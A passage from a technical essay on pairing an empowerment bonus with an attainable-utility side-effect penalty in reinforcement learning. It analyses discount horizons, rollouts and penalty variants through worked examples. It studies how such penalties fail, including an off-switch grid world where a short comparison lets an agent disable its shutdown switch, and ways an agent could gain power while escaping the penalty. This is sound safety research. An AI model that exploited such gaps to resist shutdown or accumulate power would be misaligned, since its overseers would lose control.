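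Empowerment also equals the average saving in search time, on a logarithmic scale, when the agent commits to one skill. Suppose an agent has four skills, each leading to a different room. If it tries skills at random, it needs four attempts on average to reach a given room, while the right skill takes one. The saving is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

In one grid world, a key at the top of a hallway opened parts of the grid that were otherwise closed. An agent rewarded only for empowerment walked to the key, picked it up and settled in the centre of the room. The key improves the agent's prospects for any goal in the newly opened cells, so in this case empowerment and attainable utility rise together.

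The theorem about reward concerns an agent that learns its skills first and receives a reward function afterwards. The agent then picks the skill with the highest average reward. Averaging that highest reward over many random reward functions gives J(s), a measure of how well the agent can adapt from state s. Ji and colleagues prove that

J(s) ≥ I / (c·√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

Here I is the information that the choice of skill carries about the future state, and empowerment is the maximum value of I. When I is measured in bits, the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34 per bit.

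The rewards must come from an isotropic distribution, which treats all states alike. Ji and her co-authors draw each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean zero and, in the simplest case, a variance equal to the number of states. The variance has to grow with the number of states because a designer can always describe the same world with more states. If every state were split into two halves that the agent visits equally often, independent rewards of fixed variance would partly average out, and the agent would look less able to adapt even though its situation had not changed.

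The proof uses the distance between each skill's distribution and the average of all the skills' distributions. The best skill earns at least as much as any given skill and at least as much as the average. For a random reward function, the difference between what a skill earns and what the average earns is normally distributed, with a typical size proportional to the distance between their distributions. Larger distances therefore raise J. A standard inequality shows that the same distances set an upper bound on the information, so the information can be large only if the distances and J are also large.

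### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem sets a minimum for adaptation but no maximum. For an agent that can jump to any of K targets, Ji and colleagues found that the gap between the minimum and the true value widens as K grows. By their definitions, the minimum for two targets is 0.34, and the agent earns 0.80. For 64 targets, the minimum is 2.1, and the agent earns about 19. The extra bits are therefore a poor measure of how much attainable utility the agent has gained.

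More empowerment also doesn't always mean better adaptation. Ji and her co-authors compare two starting states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit. From the second, it has three targets, but each skill reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60, so its empowerment is 0.57 bits. Yet the average reward of the best skill is higher from the second state (0.95) than from the first (0.80).

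This reversal is partly due to the reward distribution, because the variance is 2 for the first state and 3 for the second. If rewards in both states are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first state has a slightly higher average reward, 0.667 against 0.663. But the reversal returns if each of the three skills hits its own target 80 per cent of the time. The second state then has 0.66 bits of empowerment, a third less than the first, but slightly more attainable utility, with an average reward of 0.675.

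The link can disappear completely when states form a continuum, as positions in space do. Ji and her co-authors construct an environment in which an agent has K skills, each leading to its own target, and all targets lie within a distance ε of one point. The skills stay distinguishable however close the targets are, so the agent has γ·log₂ K bits of empowerment, and with a continuum of skills this has no upper limit. But for any smooth reward function, meaning one that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

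A robot arm that can stop at any of 1,024 points within a centimetre of its current position has 9.9 bits of empowerment at γ = 0.99. If distance is in metres, the choice of point changes a smooth reward by less than 0.02 per step. If the robot has one chance to calibrate itself and gain this precision permanently, the bonus for doing so is 980β and the penalty is at most 1.96λ, so λ would have to be at least 500β to prevent the calibration.

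Uneven reward distributions break the link even when the states are discrete. If rewards vary more in some respects than in others, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation in the direction where they vary least. Ji and her co-authors prove that when rewards vary only in respects that the agent's choice of skill doesn't affect, the agent can have arbitrarily many bits and gain nothing from being able to choose.

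In practice, an attainable-utility penalty is close to this extreme. A designer normally uses far fewer auxiliary reward functions than the environment has states, so there are always some differences between states that none of the functions responds to, and the guarantee falls to zero.

### Bonus without penalty, and penalty without bonus

An agent can therefore increase its bonus without changing the penalty. Suppose a robot gains access to a panel of ten light switches that it can set in any combination, and none of the auxiliary reward functions depends on the lights. If the horizon is long enough for the robot to set all ten, access adds 10 bits of empowerment, which adds 990β to the return over an endless task at γ = 0.99. The penalty for gaining access is zero for any value of λ.

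A designer could include the lights by drawing an independent reward for each combined setting of the switches, but the average best reward over N settings is N/(N+1), which levels off as N grows. Moving from 32 settings to 64 would therefore hardly change the penalty. With one auxiliary reward function per setting, the penalty would grow with every added setting, but so fast that it would overwhelm the bonus in large environments.

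Small, reversible moves can also raise the empowerment bonus while adding little to the attainable-utility penalty. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. The same reasoning applies to each auxiliary reward function separately. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, such a move changes attainable utility by at most 1, out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99, but the change in empowerment has no such limit.

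In the maze from the first section, a robot in a corridor can end its next step in any of three cells, and a robot just outside the corridor's mouth can end it in any of five. Stepping out therefore adds 0.74 bits of empowerment at a horizon of one step. If the robot stays outside, the bonus comes to 73β, while the penalty is at most 0.99λ, so the penalty can't prevent the move unless λ is at least about 74β. This move is harmless, but a robot could also earn a bonus by blocking a passage. Ji and colleagues found high empowerment at a narrow opening in a wall across a grid, where the robot's choice of direction makes a large difference to where it ends up.

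Attainable utility can also rise while empowerment stays the same. Turner and his co-authors describe two environments in which an agent passes through a middle state and then reaches a later one. In one environment, the choice of middle state also fixes the later state. In the other, the agent can choose them independently. Empowerment is the same in both at every horizon, because it counts only the states the agent could be in at a single moment. But suppose a reward function gives 1 for the left-hand middle state and 1 for the right-hand later state. Only the agent with independent choices can collect both rewards. An action that gives an agent this independence therefore raises attainable utility, and so the penalty, without adding any bonus.

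Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that empowerment could be redefined over whole paths instead of single states. That would add the missing bonus in this example, but also bits for every switch the agent could flip along the way.

### Measuring attainability in bits

Some of the mismatch comes from comparing a logarithm with a plain average, so a designer might also measure attainability on a logarithmic scale. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops such a measure for the power of people an AI system assists. An earlier form appeared in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*.

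They start from a list of possible goals, each a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. The person's capability C_g for goal g is the discounted probability of reaching it if the person pursued it. Heitzig and Potham call this a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. Individual power is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_gᶻ

where the exponent z is greater than 1. (They write it as ζ.) If the person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, I is log₂ k. Having 32 such goals gives 5 bits and having 64 gives 6, so each doubling adds 1 bit, just as it does for empowerment.

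Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they think a measure of power should meet. For example, an unreachable goal should add nothing. The powers of two independent situations should add when the situations are combined, which requires the logarithm. The exponent expresses a preference for reliability. A person who can attain either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of power at any exponent. A person who has four goals, each with an even chance of success, also has 1 bit if the exponent is 1, but has 0 bits if it is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour.

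Heitzig and Potham also prove that, for a single choice among actions, power is never below empowerment if every outcome counts as a goal, the exponent is 1 and the person chooses perfectly. For the two actions in the first section that each work 90 per cent of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits and power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits. They conjecture that similar inequalities hold when the person makes a sequence of choices.

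A penalty could apply to changes in the agent's own power, measured in this way. In the room with N cells, every now-or-never doubling would then incur a penalty of about λ, whether it led from 2 cells to 4 or from 32 to 64. At γ = 0.99, a single weight λ of about 99β would balance the penalty against the bonus for all of these doublings.

The logarithm still does not solve the timing problem. If the robot could open the door just as well one step later, the penalty for going from 2 cells to 4 would be only about 0.007λ. The logarithm also removes one of the original penalty's main protections, which is that it penalizes each change separately. The logarithm applies to a sum over goals, so if a robot breaks a vase and gains access to a storeroom, it loses one goal and gains another, the sum stays the same, and the robot is not penalized for the vase. Taking a logarithm for each goal separately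 would not help, because the penalty for losing a goal completely would be infinite.

### From attainable goals to empowerment

Ji and her co-authors start from empowerment and derive a minimum for attainable reward. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work in the opposite direction. They consider a person who pursues one goal from a list while a robot influences what the person's actions can do. They prove that

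B ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the information an observer would gain about the person's goal by watching what happens. Realised influence is the information that passes from the person's actual actions to the resulting path of states. It is at least as large as goal revelation, because the goal affects the world only through those actions, and no larger than empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum realised influence over all ways of acting.

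The lower limit B comes from Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. If the person usually attains the goal, an observer can usually guess the goal from the one attained. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, uses the rate of wrong guesses to give a minimum amount of information. For two goals that the person can each attain 90 per cent of the time, the error rate is 10 per cent and B is 0.53 bits. When the person can attain every goal with certainty, B reaches log₂ of the number of goals. The proof requires that the person can satisfy only one goal at a time, that each goal is equally likely and that none is satisfied at the start.

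The chain does not hold in reverse at either end. In one counterexample, a person has four goals, seven switches and three steps. If the robot makes the switches respond but blocks the goals, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step. These 8 options at each of three steps give the person 9 bits of empowerment, but none of the goals are attainable. If the robot freezes the switches and unblocks the goals, the person can attain any goal with certainty but has only 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore make the useless switches respond and block the goals. The difference in empowerment grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

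In another counterexample, someone swaps the two buttons of an interface, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the user's goal from the outcome, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the user's chance of success falls from 90 per cent to zero.

These results concern a person's power, but much of the mathematics also applies to an agent's own power. The chain still holds if we replace the person with the agent and the person's goals with a list of auxiliary goals. An agent that can reliably attain any one of 64 mutually exclusive goals must therefore have at least 6 bits of empowerment. The chain uses empowerment over the whole path of states, so this minimum may not hold for the n-step measure, which depends only on the last state.

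The counterexample with the switches also holds under the n-step measure. After three steps, the seven switches can be in 64 settings, which gives 6 bits. The four goals and the starting state give only 2.32 bits. An agent with the empowerment bonus would prefer the switches, and if the auxiliary goals did not depend on them, the penalty would not apply to gaining access to them.

The swapped buttons are a problem only when one party acts for another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that swapping labels is harmless when the agent assigns the goals to itself. An agent that knows about the swap presses the other button, and its optimal auxiliary Q-values don't change because they assume the best available action.

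The two 2026 papers make different assumptions about goals, which is why they may seem to disagree about whether empowerment guarantees attainability. In the theorem by Ji and her co-authors, every state can carry reward, including every setting of the switches. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors allow the list of goals to be incomplete, and none of the listed goals depends on the switches. A penalty with a short list of auxiliary reward functions more closely resembles the second case.

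Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how far the measures differ in ordinary cases. In every state, the person had eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. Across states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits, and B averaged 0.274 bits.

Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and B did so in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time. For the bonus and the penalty, the most relevant comparison is between empowerment and B, since B ranks these states exactly as Heitzig and Potham's measure does. Their average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.58, which means that the state with more empowerment also had more attainability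 in about 79 per cent of pairs, and less in the rest.

These figures probably overstate the agreement for an agent with both terms in its reward. The simulations counted every outcome as a goal, so there were no useless switches to collect. Even so, the rank correlations fell as the environments grew. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

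## Can different time horizons keep the terms apart?

Different time horizons can only partly separate the two terms. With a short empowerment horizon and an auxiliary discount close to 1, an agent incurs little penalty for moving about but a large one for lasting gains. The agent's own discount undoes some of this separation, because a far-sighted agent also counts the bonuses it will receive after making such a gain.

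### Four horizons

Four settings determine how far ahead the combined reward reaches: the empowerment horizon n, the auxiliary discount γ_aux, the agent's own discount γ and the length of the no-op comparison. The last is the number of steps over which the penalty compares acting with doing nothing, and the formula for D uses one step. A designer can set each independently.

### A gate that closes

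Suppose a robot is in a room with four cells, next to a gate that will close permanently unless the robot enters now. Behind the gate is a lift with four places to stand. The lift rises whether or not the robot moves, and ten steps after the decision the robot is in a hall with 64 cells. Within the room, the lift or the hall, the robot can move between any two positions in one step.

Right after the decision, three-step empowerment is 2 bits on both sides of the gate, because the robot can end up in any of four places in the lift or any of four cells in the room. Twelve-step empowerment is 4 bits higher if the robot has entered than if it has stayed (6 bits rather than 2), because it can then end up in any of the hall's 64 cells.

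Now take an auxiliary reward function that gives 1 for every step in the hall. If the robot stays in the room, its attainable utility is 0. If it enters, the first reward arrives ten steps later, so its attainable utility is

γ_aux¹⁰/(1−γ_aux)

For comparison, suppose a different auxiliary reward function gives 1 per step in a neighbouring cell. An ordinary step into that cell changes attainable utility by γ_aux, because the reward would start one step later if the robot did nothing first.

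| γ_aux | Effective horizon | Change from entering the gate | Change from an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90 | 0.99 |

Entering the gate incurs about 90 times the penalty of an ordinary step at γ_aux = 0.99, but only about a 250th of that penalty at γ_aux = 0.5.

### Short bonus, long penalty, and the reverse

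A designer who wants the robot to be mobile but not acquisitive could combine three-step empowerment with γ_aux = 0.99. The bonus rewards the robot for standing where it has room to manoeuvre, and moving to such a place incurs only a small penalty if the move is easy to reverse. Entering the gate leaves the bonus unchanged at first but incurs a penalty of 90λ.

The reverse combination, with twelve-step empowerment and γ_aux = 0.5, encourages lasting gains and barely penalizes them. The robot receives 4 more bits per step as soon as it is through the gate. If its own γ is 0.99, the extra bits are worth 396β in total, while the penalty is 0.002λ. λ would have to exceed 200,000β to keep the robot from going through. An ordinary step would then carry a penalty of about 100,000β, and the robot would hardly ever move.

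However, an agent that plans ahead also counts the three-step bonus it will receive later when it decides whether to enter. As the lift nears the top, the hall comes within three steps, and at step 8 the bonus rises from 2 bits to 6 and stays there. The table gives the total discounted value of the extra bits.

| Discount applied to the bonus | Three-step empowerment | Twelve-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
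| 0.5 | 0.03β | 4β |
| 0.9 | 17β | 36β |
| 0.99 | 369β | 396β |

At γ = 0.99, shortening the empowerment horizon from twelve steps to three delays the extra bits by seven steps and reduces their value by only 7 per cent. With γ_aux also at 0.99, λ must exceed 4.4β to keep the robot out under the twelve-step bonus and 4.1β under the three-step bonus. Changing the auxiliary discount has a much larger effect. Lowering γ_aux to 0.9 raises the threshold for the three-step bonus from 4.1β to 106β.

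A penalty with a long horizon can still separate the terms somewhat. Suppose the bonus uses one-step empowerment, γ and γ_aux are both 0.99, and λ is 5β. Entering the gate adds 362β in bonus and 452β in penalty, so the robot stays out. Stepping out of the maze corridor in the earlier example adds 73β in bonus and at most 5β in penalty, so the robot still does that.

This arrangement fails for several kinds of gain. If the gate stayed open, the penalty for entering would fall from 90λ to 0.9λ, because the robot could enter just as well a step later. If only one of ten auxiliary reward functions depended on the hall, averaging would reduce the penalty to 9λ. A bonus with a short horizon also gives no credit for abilities that always take longer than n steps to use. A workshop in which every useful product takes ten steps to make adds nothing to three-step empowerment, even when the robot is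 standing in it. If the designer added the bonus to help the robot prepare for distant goals, a short horizon removes much of that help.

### The agent's own discount

Changing an agent's discount factor γ can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two small examples in which an agent chooses between a left and a right branch. In one, the agent goes left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above. In the other, it goes left when γ is very small, right at intermediate values, and left again when γ is very large. A balance between bonus and penalty that works at one γ may therefore fail at another.

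A bonus can also lose all its effect when γ is too low. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information in its own right with one that plans only for task reward. In two tasks, Diagnosis and Bandit, an agent needs several observations to tell which situation it is in. At γ = 0.9, the two agents behaved identically because the discounted horizon was shorter than the number of observations needed. At 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on Diagnosis and 22 points higher on Bandit. The change between 0.95 and 0.99 was sharp. On a third task, with only one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every γ tested.

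The bonus in that experiment rewarded information, not empowerment, but discounting reduces both kinds of delayed bonus in the same way. In the gate example, a low γ would make the three-step bonus almost irrelevant to the robot's decision, but it would also make the robot neglect distant task rewards.

### When the empowerment horizon is too long

If the empowerment horizon n is long enough for the agent to get from anywhere to almost anywhere else, empowerment is nearly the same in every state and no longer guides the agent. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) calculated empowerment for every cell of a deterministic grid world at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step values were almost uniform.

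Their remedy, discounted empowerment, adds up empowerment at many horizons and gives longer ones less weight:

E_δ(s) = Σ_k δᵏ · E_{k+1}(s), for k = 0, 1, …, H

Here H is the length of an episode, and δ is a discount between 0 and 1. The first term is one-step empowerment, the second is two-step empowerment multiplied by δ, and so on. Schneider and his co-authors write δ as λ, but in the combined reward λ is the weight of the penalty. They stress that δ serves a different purpose from the agent's own γ.

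They tested discounted empowerment as preparation for later tasks. An agent first learned to maximise empowerment, with no other reward, and then learned to reach a particular cell for a task reward. For the simpler learning algorithms, they repeated the second stage for every possible goal, which took 835 runs per algorithm. With the policy-learning algorithm REINFORCE, pretrained agents needed less data than agents that started from scratch. The benefit shrank when the empowerment horizon was very short or too long, and the best length depended on the environment. Discounted empowerment performed well without tuning the horizon, and results hardly depended on δ, which they fixed at 0.95.

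The benefit was largest for REINFORCE and a basic actor-critic method, which also learns to estimate values. DQN, which learns Q-values with a neural network, also learned faster and reached better final performance. PPO, a more advanced method, showed no clear improvement. Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment steadies learning, so it adds little when an algorithm already has strong ways of doing this. The task reward replaced the empowerment reward in the second stage, so the experiments didn't test discounted empowerment as a permanent bonus alongside a task reward, with or without a penalty.

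In the gate example, discounted empowerment gives a result between those of the short and long horizons. Dividing the discounted sum by its total weight gives an average in bits. In a long episode, this average is 2 bits for the room. For the lift, it is 2.008 bits when δ is 0.5 and 4.5 bits when δ is 0.95, because horizons of ten steps or more include the whole hall. Without that division, the sum at δ = 0.95 is about 20 times the average, so a designer who switches from n-step to discounted empowerment has to reduce β accordingly.

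In the gate example, the lift still has 6 bits and the room still has 2 at a horizon of 32 steps, because a robot that stays in the room can never reach the hall. A long horizon removes differences among places the agent can travel between but preserves differences the agent can't undo. A penalty with a high γ_aux responds most strongly to these lasting differences. Lengthening both horizons therefore makes the terms conflict directly over permanent gains and leaves the bonus with little influence on everyday movement.

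### The objection that n ignores the discount

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues object that the choice of the horizon n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount rate. In one of their counterexamples, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, however large n becomes, so the value never converges as the horizon grows.

Suppose a robot at a hub must move to one of four side rooms, return to the hub on the next step, and then choose again. Its empowerment at the hub is 2 bits over one step, because it can reach any of four rooms. Over two steps it is 0 bits, because the robot always ends up back at the hub, and over three steps it is 2 bits again. If a designer changes n from 3 to 4, the bonus at the hub disappears although the robot's situation is the same. The penalty doesn't depend on n, so a ratio of β to λ that balanced the two terms at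 n = 3 may not balance them at n = 4.

Turner and his co-authors prefer POWER, their measure based on average optimal value, because it changes smoothly with γ and approaches a limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of the four side rooms gives 0.8 on average and the hub gives 0.5. The robot alternates between them, so POWER at the hub is

(0.8 + 0.5γ)/(1 + γ)

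This falls gradually from 0.8 when γ is near 0 to 0.65 when γ is near 1. Discounted empowerment also avoids the objection about odd and even horizons, because it takes a weighted average of the alternating values. At the hub this average is 2/(1 + δ) bits, which is 1.33 at δ = 0.5 and 1.03 at δ = 0.95. The designer still has to choose δ.

A designer can also build the agent's discount into empowerment. Ji and colleagues measure how much the agent influences its state at a random stopping time. The process stops with probability 1−γ at each step, so the discount γ sets the timescale. In grid worlds with a doorway, they found that the states with high empowerment at γ = 0.5 included the centres of the areas on either side. At γ = 0.95, the high values lay along the doorway. The same bonus can therefore attract an agent to open areas or to doorways, depending on the timescale.

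The discount inside the bonus and the agent's own discount, γ, have different roles even when they are equal. The discount inside the bonus determines how much each state counts as a source of future options, while γ applies to the whole series of bonuses the agent expects to collect. An agent with γ = 0.99 will still work towards a state with a high short-horizon bonus, even if it takes many steps to get there.

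### Evidence on the auxiliary discount

Of the experiments covered here, only the 2019 grid worlds in *Conservative Agency* varied the discount γ of an attainable-utility penalty. Turner and colleagues found that a low γ penalized ordinary movement heavily, because auxiliary Q-values then depended mainly on the agent's immediate surroundings. In the grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, the best γ was about 0.996.

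Their penalty divided the change in auxiliary Q-values by the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, which helps explain the result. For the ordinary step described above, the change is 100 per cent of the value of doing nothing when γ_aux is 0.5, 11 per cent when it is 0.9 and 0.4 per cent when it is 0.996. With a low γ_aux, even a short walk therefore incurs a large part of the penalty the agent can accept.

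Performance also fell as γ approached 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn its auxiliary Q-values. Lefebvre and Durand describe the general trade-off in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. A shorter planning horizon biases an agent towards the near future but can reduce the variance of what it learns. They find that this may be worthwhile, especially when the agent can't observe the full state.

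The 2019 result is limited evidence about γ_aux because the learning algorithm used one discount for both the auxiliary Q-values and the agent's own value estimates, so varying it changed both horizons at once. At a discount of 0.996, the effective horizon is 250 steps, but episodes lasted at most 20. The experiment supports a high auxiliary discount in small grid worlds, but it doesn't test a penalty whose horizon is longer or shorter than the agent's. Turner's later theoretical analysis uses a discount in the side-effect term that is strictly below the agent's own, which suggests that a higher auxiliary discount is not always better.

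### Delayed effects and the length of the comparison

Even an auxiliary discount close to 1 can't compensate for comparing an action with doing nothing over too short a period. In the off-switch grid world from the first section, staying on and shutting down differ by 250, but the one-step comparison registers a change of only 1 when the agent disables the switch. On a strict reading of the auxiliary reward function, the change is zero, because an agent that waits and then disables the switch at the second step is never off and so loses nothing.

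Raising λ does not solve the problem. In the 2019 experiments, the agent that used the one-step comparison left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those weights it did not complete the task in any of the grid worlds that ended at a goal.

The remedy is to look further ahead using a model of the environment. To evaluate an action, the agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing until a later step, and what would happen if it did nothing throughout. The penalty depends on the difference between the auxiliary values at the ends of these two sequences, known as no-op rollouts. If the agent disables the switch and then waits, it is still on, and its attainable utility is 250. If it only waits, it has been shut down and its attainable utility is 0, so the change is now 250.

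Turner and his co-authors ran the rollouts up to step 9, using perfect models of the grid worlds. The agent with the full penalty then accepted shutdown. The results did not depend on the exact length of the rollouts, provided they were long enough to include the relevant event.

A fixed length can still be too short. Krakovna and her co-authors, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still whole after one step, and by the time it falls off the end, doing nothing can no longer save it. A rollout catches the damage only if it lasts until the vase breaks. They therefore average over rollouts of every length, using the agent's own discount as the weighting:

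RV(s) = (1−γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the state s, s₁ is the state after one idle step, and so on. V is the attainable utility for one auxiliary reward function, and RV is the rollout value. The penalty compares the rollout value after acting with the rollout value after doing nothing.

Suppose an intact vase is worth 10, as it was at γ_aux = 0.9 in the first section, and the agent can rescue it until the moment it breaks. With γ at 0.99, putting the vase on the belt changes the averaged rollout value by 9.8 if the vase breaks after two idle steps and by 3.7 if it breaks after 100. A fixed rollout that compares values only at step 9 gives a change of 10 if the vase breaks after two steps and 0 if it breaks after 100. Averaging therefore detects slow damage that a fixed rollout misses, but discounts it.

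In the gate example, a long rollout can compensate for a low auxiliary discount. If the robot enters the lift and then does nothing, ten steps after the decision it is in the hall, where its attainable utility is 1/(1−γ_aux). Entering then changes attainable utility by 2 at γ_aux = 0.5, compared with 0.002 under the one-step comparison. The change is 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. This works because the lift carries an idle robot to the hall. If the robot had to walk there along a passage, the rollout would leave it just inside the gate, and the change at γ_aux = 0.5 would be 0.004.

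Longer rollouts also reduce the problem of gains that stay available, but do not remove it. In the earlier example, a door had a one-in-ten chance of locking at each step, and λ had to exceed 18β to keep the robot from going through. By the ninth idle step, the door has only a 39 per cent chance of still being open. Making the comparison at that step therefore raises the penalty from 5.4λ to about 31λ and lowers the threshold for λ to 3.2β. If the door never locks, it is open at the end of any rollout, so λ still has to be about 200β.

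Rollouts need a reasonable form of inaction as well as an accurate model. If a self-driving car did nothing for nine steps, it might crash and lose most of its attainable utility. Every small steering correction would then receive a large penalty because it preserves abilities that inaction would destroy. The designer of such a system would need to compare actions with a safe default, such as slowing to a stop.

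### Separate value estimates

The gate example suggested that a short empowerment horizon does little if a far-sighted agent applies its own discount to the bonus. A designer could instead give the bonus a separate discount. Burda, Edwards and colleagues developed a way of doing this for a novelty bonus in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). One neural network learned to predict the output of another, whose weights were random and fixed. The agent received the prediction error as a bonus, which was larger for unfamiliar observations.

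The total return is the sum of the return from task reward and the return from the bonus, so the agent can estimate each separately and add the results:

V(s) = V_task(s) + V_bonus(s)

The two estimates come from separate outputs (value heads) of the same network, so each can use its own discount. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues started with a discount of 0.99 for both. Raising the task discount to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but then raising the bonus discount to 0.999 as well made it worse. When they compared their method with others, they used 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus, and the agent scored 8,152 on average, against 2,497 for an agent without the bonus.

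The evidence for these particular discounts is mixed. When the agent received only the bonus, it explored more rooms with a bonus discount of 0.999 than with 0.99. The comparison of discounts averaged five runs per setting, and the researchers found a large discrepancy when they repeated the best setting with ten. Two value heads also brought no advantage in themselves. A single head did slightly better when both rewards had the same discount and stopped at the end of each game.

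Later researchers sometimes kept the separate heads but used a single discount. *When should agents explore?* (2021) gave the same kind of novelty bonus its own head and set the discount to 0.997 for both the bonus and the task reward. A novelty bonus fades as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, while an empowerment bonus continues for as long as the agent has the options. The choice of discount therefore matters more for empowerment than these experiments suggest.

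For the robot at the gate, a separate discount of 0.5 would cut the value of the extra three-step bonus from 369β to 0.03β but leave it far-sighted about its task. Almost any penalty would then keep the robot out of the lift. With twelve-step empowerment, the extra bonus would still be worth 4β, so the designer would have to shorten both horizons.

Separate heads also allow the bonus to continue past the end of an episode. Burda and his co-authors counted novelty bonuses from later games, so a "game over" only delayed the agent by the time it took to return to where it had been. They did not do this for task reward, because the agent could then have collected an easy early reward, lost the game on purpose and started again. If an empowerment bonus continued across episodes, the agent would have less incentive to prolong a task just to keep collecting the bonus.

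The penalty could have its own head too. In 2019, Turner and his co-authors learned a separate Q-function for each auxiliary reward function, but only one for the task reward and penalty combined. Splitting that one would change how much later penalties count, but not the penalty for entering the gate, which the robot incurs immediately. A penalty of 90λ that is 20 steps away counts as 74λ at a discount factor of 0.99 and as about 0.0001λ at 0.5. With a low discount factor, the robot could walk into a situation that it can leave only by a heavily penalized action. A designer who separates the penalty should therefore give it a high discount factor.

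### Plans the agent doesn't keep

Giving each reward its own discount can make an agent abandon its plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Always playing is worth 1.00 and always working is worth 3.00. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.20.

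The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of these options.

An empowerment bonus with a short discount could have the same effect. If play means lingering in a highly empowered place and work means pursuing the task, the robot always intends to leave after one more step. Separate value heads do not prevent this, because they estimate the value of what the agent does, not what it intends to do. For an agent that always plays, working for a single step is worth 0.8, made up of 0.3 in task reward and 0.5 in later play. Continuing to play is worth 1.00, so an algorithm that improves the policy one step at a time keeps the agent playing. An agent that always works would gain by playing for one step, so the same algorithm would change its policy.

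Pitis proves that the problem is general. When objectives may have different discounts, no combined reward that depends only on the current state and action can meet three conditions. The combined preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, be indifferent between options that are equally good under every objective, and never reverse a plan merely because time has passed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes the same difficulty for discounting that isn't exponential. Preferences can then reverse over time, and a policy that doesn't depend on the time can't represent them.

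This result does not rule out different values for n, γ_aux and the length of the no-op comparison. Those settings determine the size of the bonus or penalty at each step, and the agent then applies a single γ to the combined reward. The inconsistency arises only when the agent discounts the bonus, the penalty and the task reward differently.

Pitis shows that a designer can restore consistency by adding one number per objective to the state, so that the reward can depend on what has already happened. For a bonus with its own discount γ_b, this amounts to deciding at the start of the episode what its weight will be at each step. Discounting the bonus by γ_b is the same as discounting it by γ and multiplying β by (γ_b/γ)ᵗ at step t. In the example of work and play, play at the second step is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned. For an empowerment bonus with γ_b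 at 0.9 and γ at 0.99, β would halve about every seven steps.

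## What changes if only gains are penalised?

If a designer penalises only gains, the empowerment bonus has to discourage losses. It already does so for any loss that lowers empowerment, so removing the penalty on losses stops the reward from counting such losses twice. With suitable weights, the agent has little reason either to gather options or to give them up. This fails when damage leaves empowerment unchanged, and when the agent can restrict itself and let another machine do the work.

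### What each version charges

All three versions start from the change in an auxiliary Q-value, ΔQ_i = Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op). They differ in what they average over the auxiliary reward functions before multiplying by λ:

- absolute penalty: |ΔQ_i|
- decrease-only penalty: max(−ΔQ_i, 0)
- gain-only penalty: max(ΔQ_i, 0)

The absolute penalty is the sum of the penalty for gains and the penalty for losses, so a designer who removes the penalty for losses without changing λ still penalises gains by the same amount.

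The table shows each version applied to three events, with γ_aux at 0.99 and one auxiliary reward function per event. For the door from the earlier example, the auxiliary reward is 0.5 per step on the near side and 1 on the far side. For the vase, it is 1 per step while the vase is whole, and for the neighbouring cell, it is 1 per step while the robot is in that cell.

| Event | Change in attainable utility | Absolute | Decrease-only | Gain-only |
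|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a door that is about to lock | +49.5 | 49.5λ | 0 | 49.5λ |
| Breaking the vase | −99 | 99λ | 99λ | 0 |
| Stepping into the neighbouring cell and back | +0.99, then −0.99 | 1.98λ | 0.99λ | 0.99λ |

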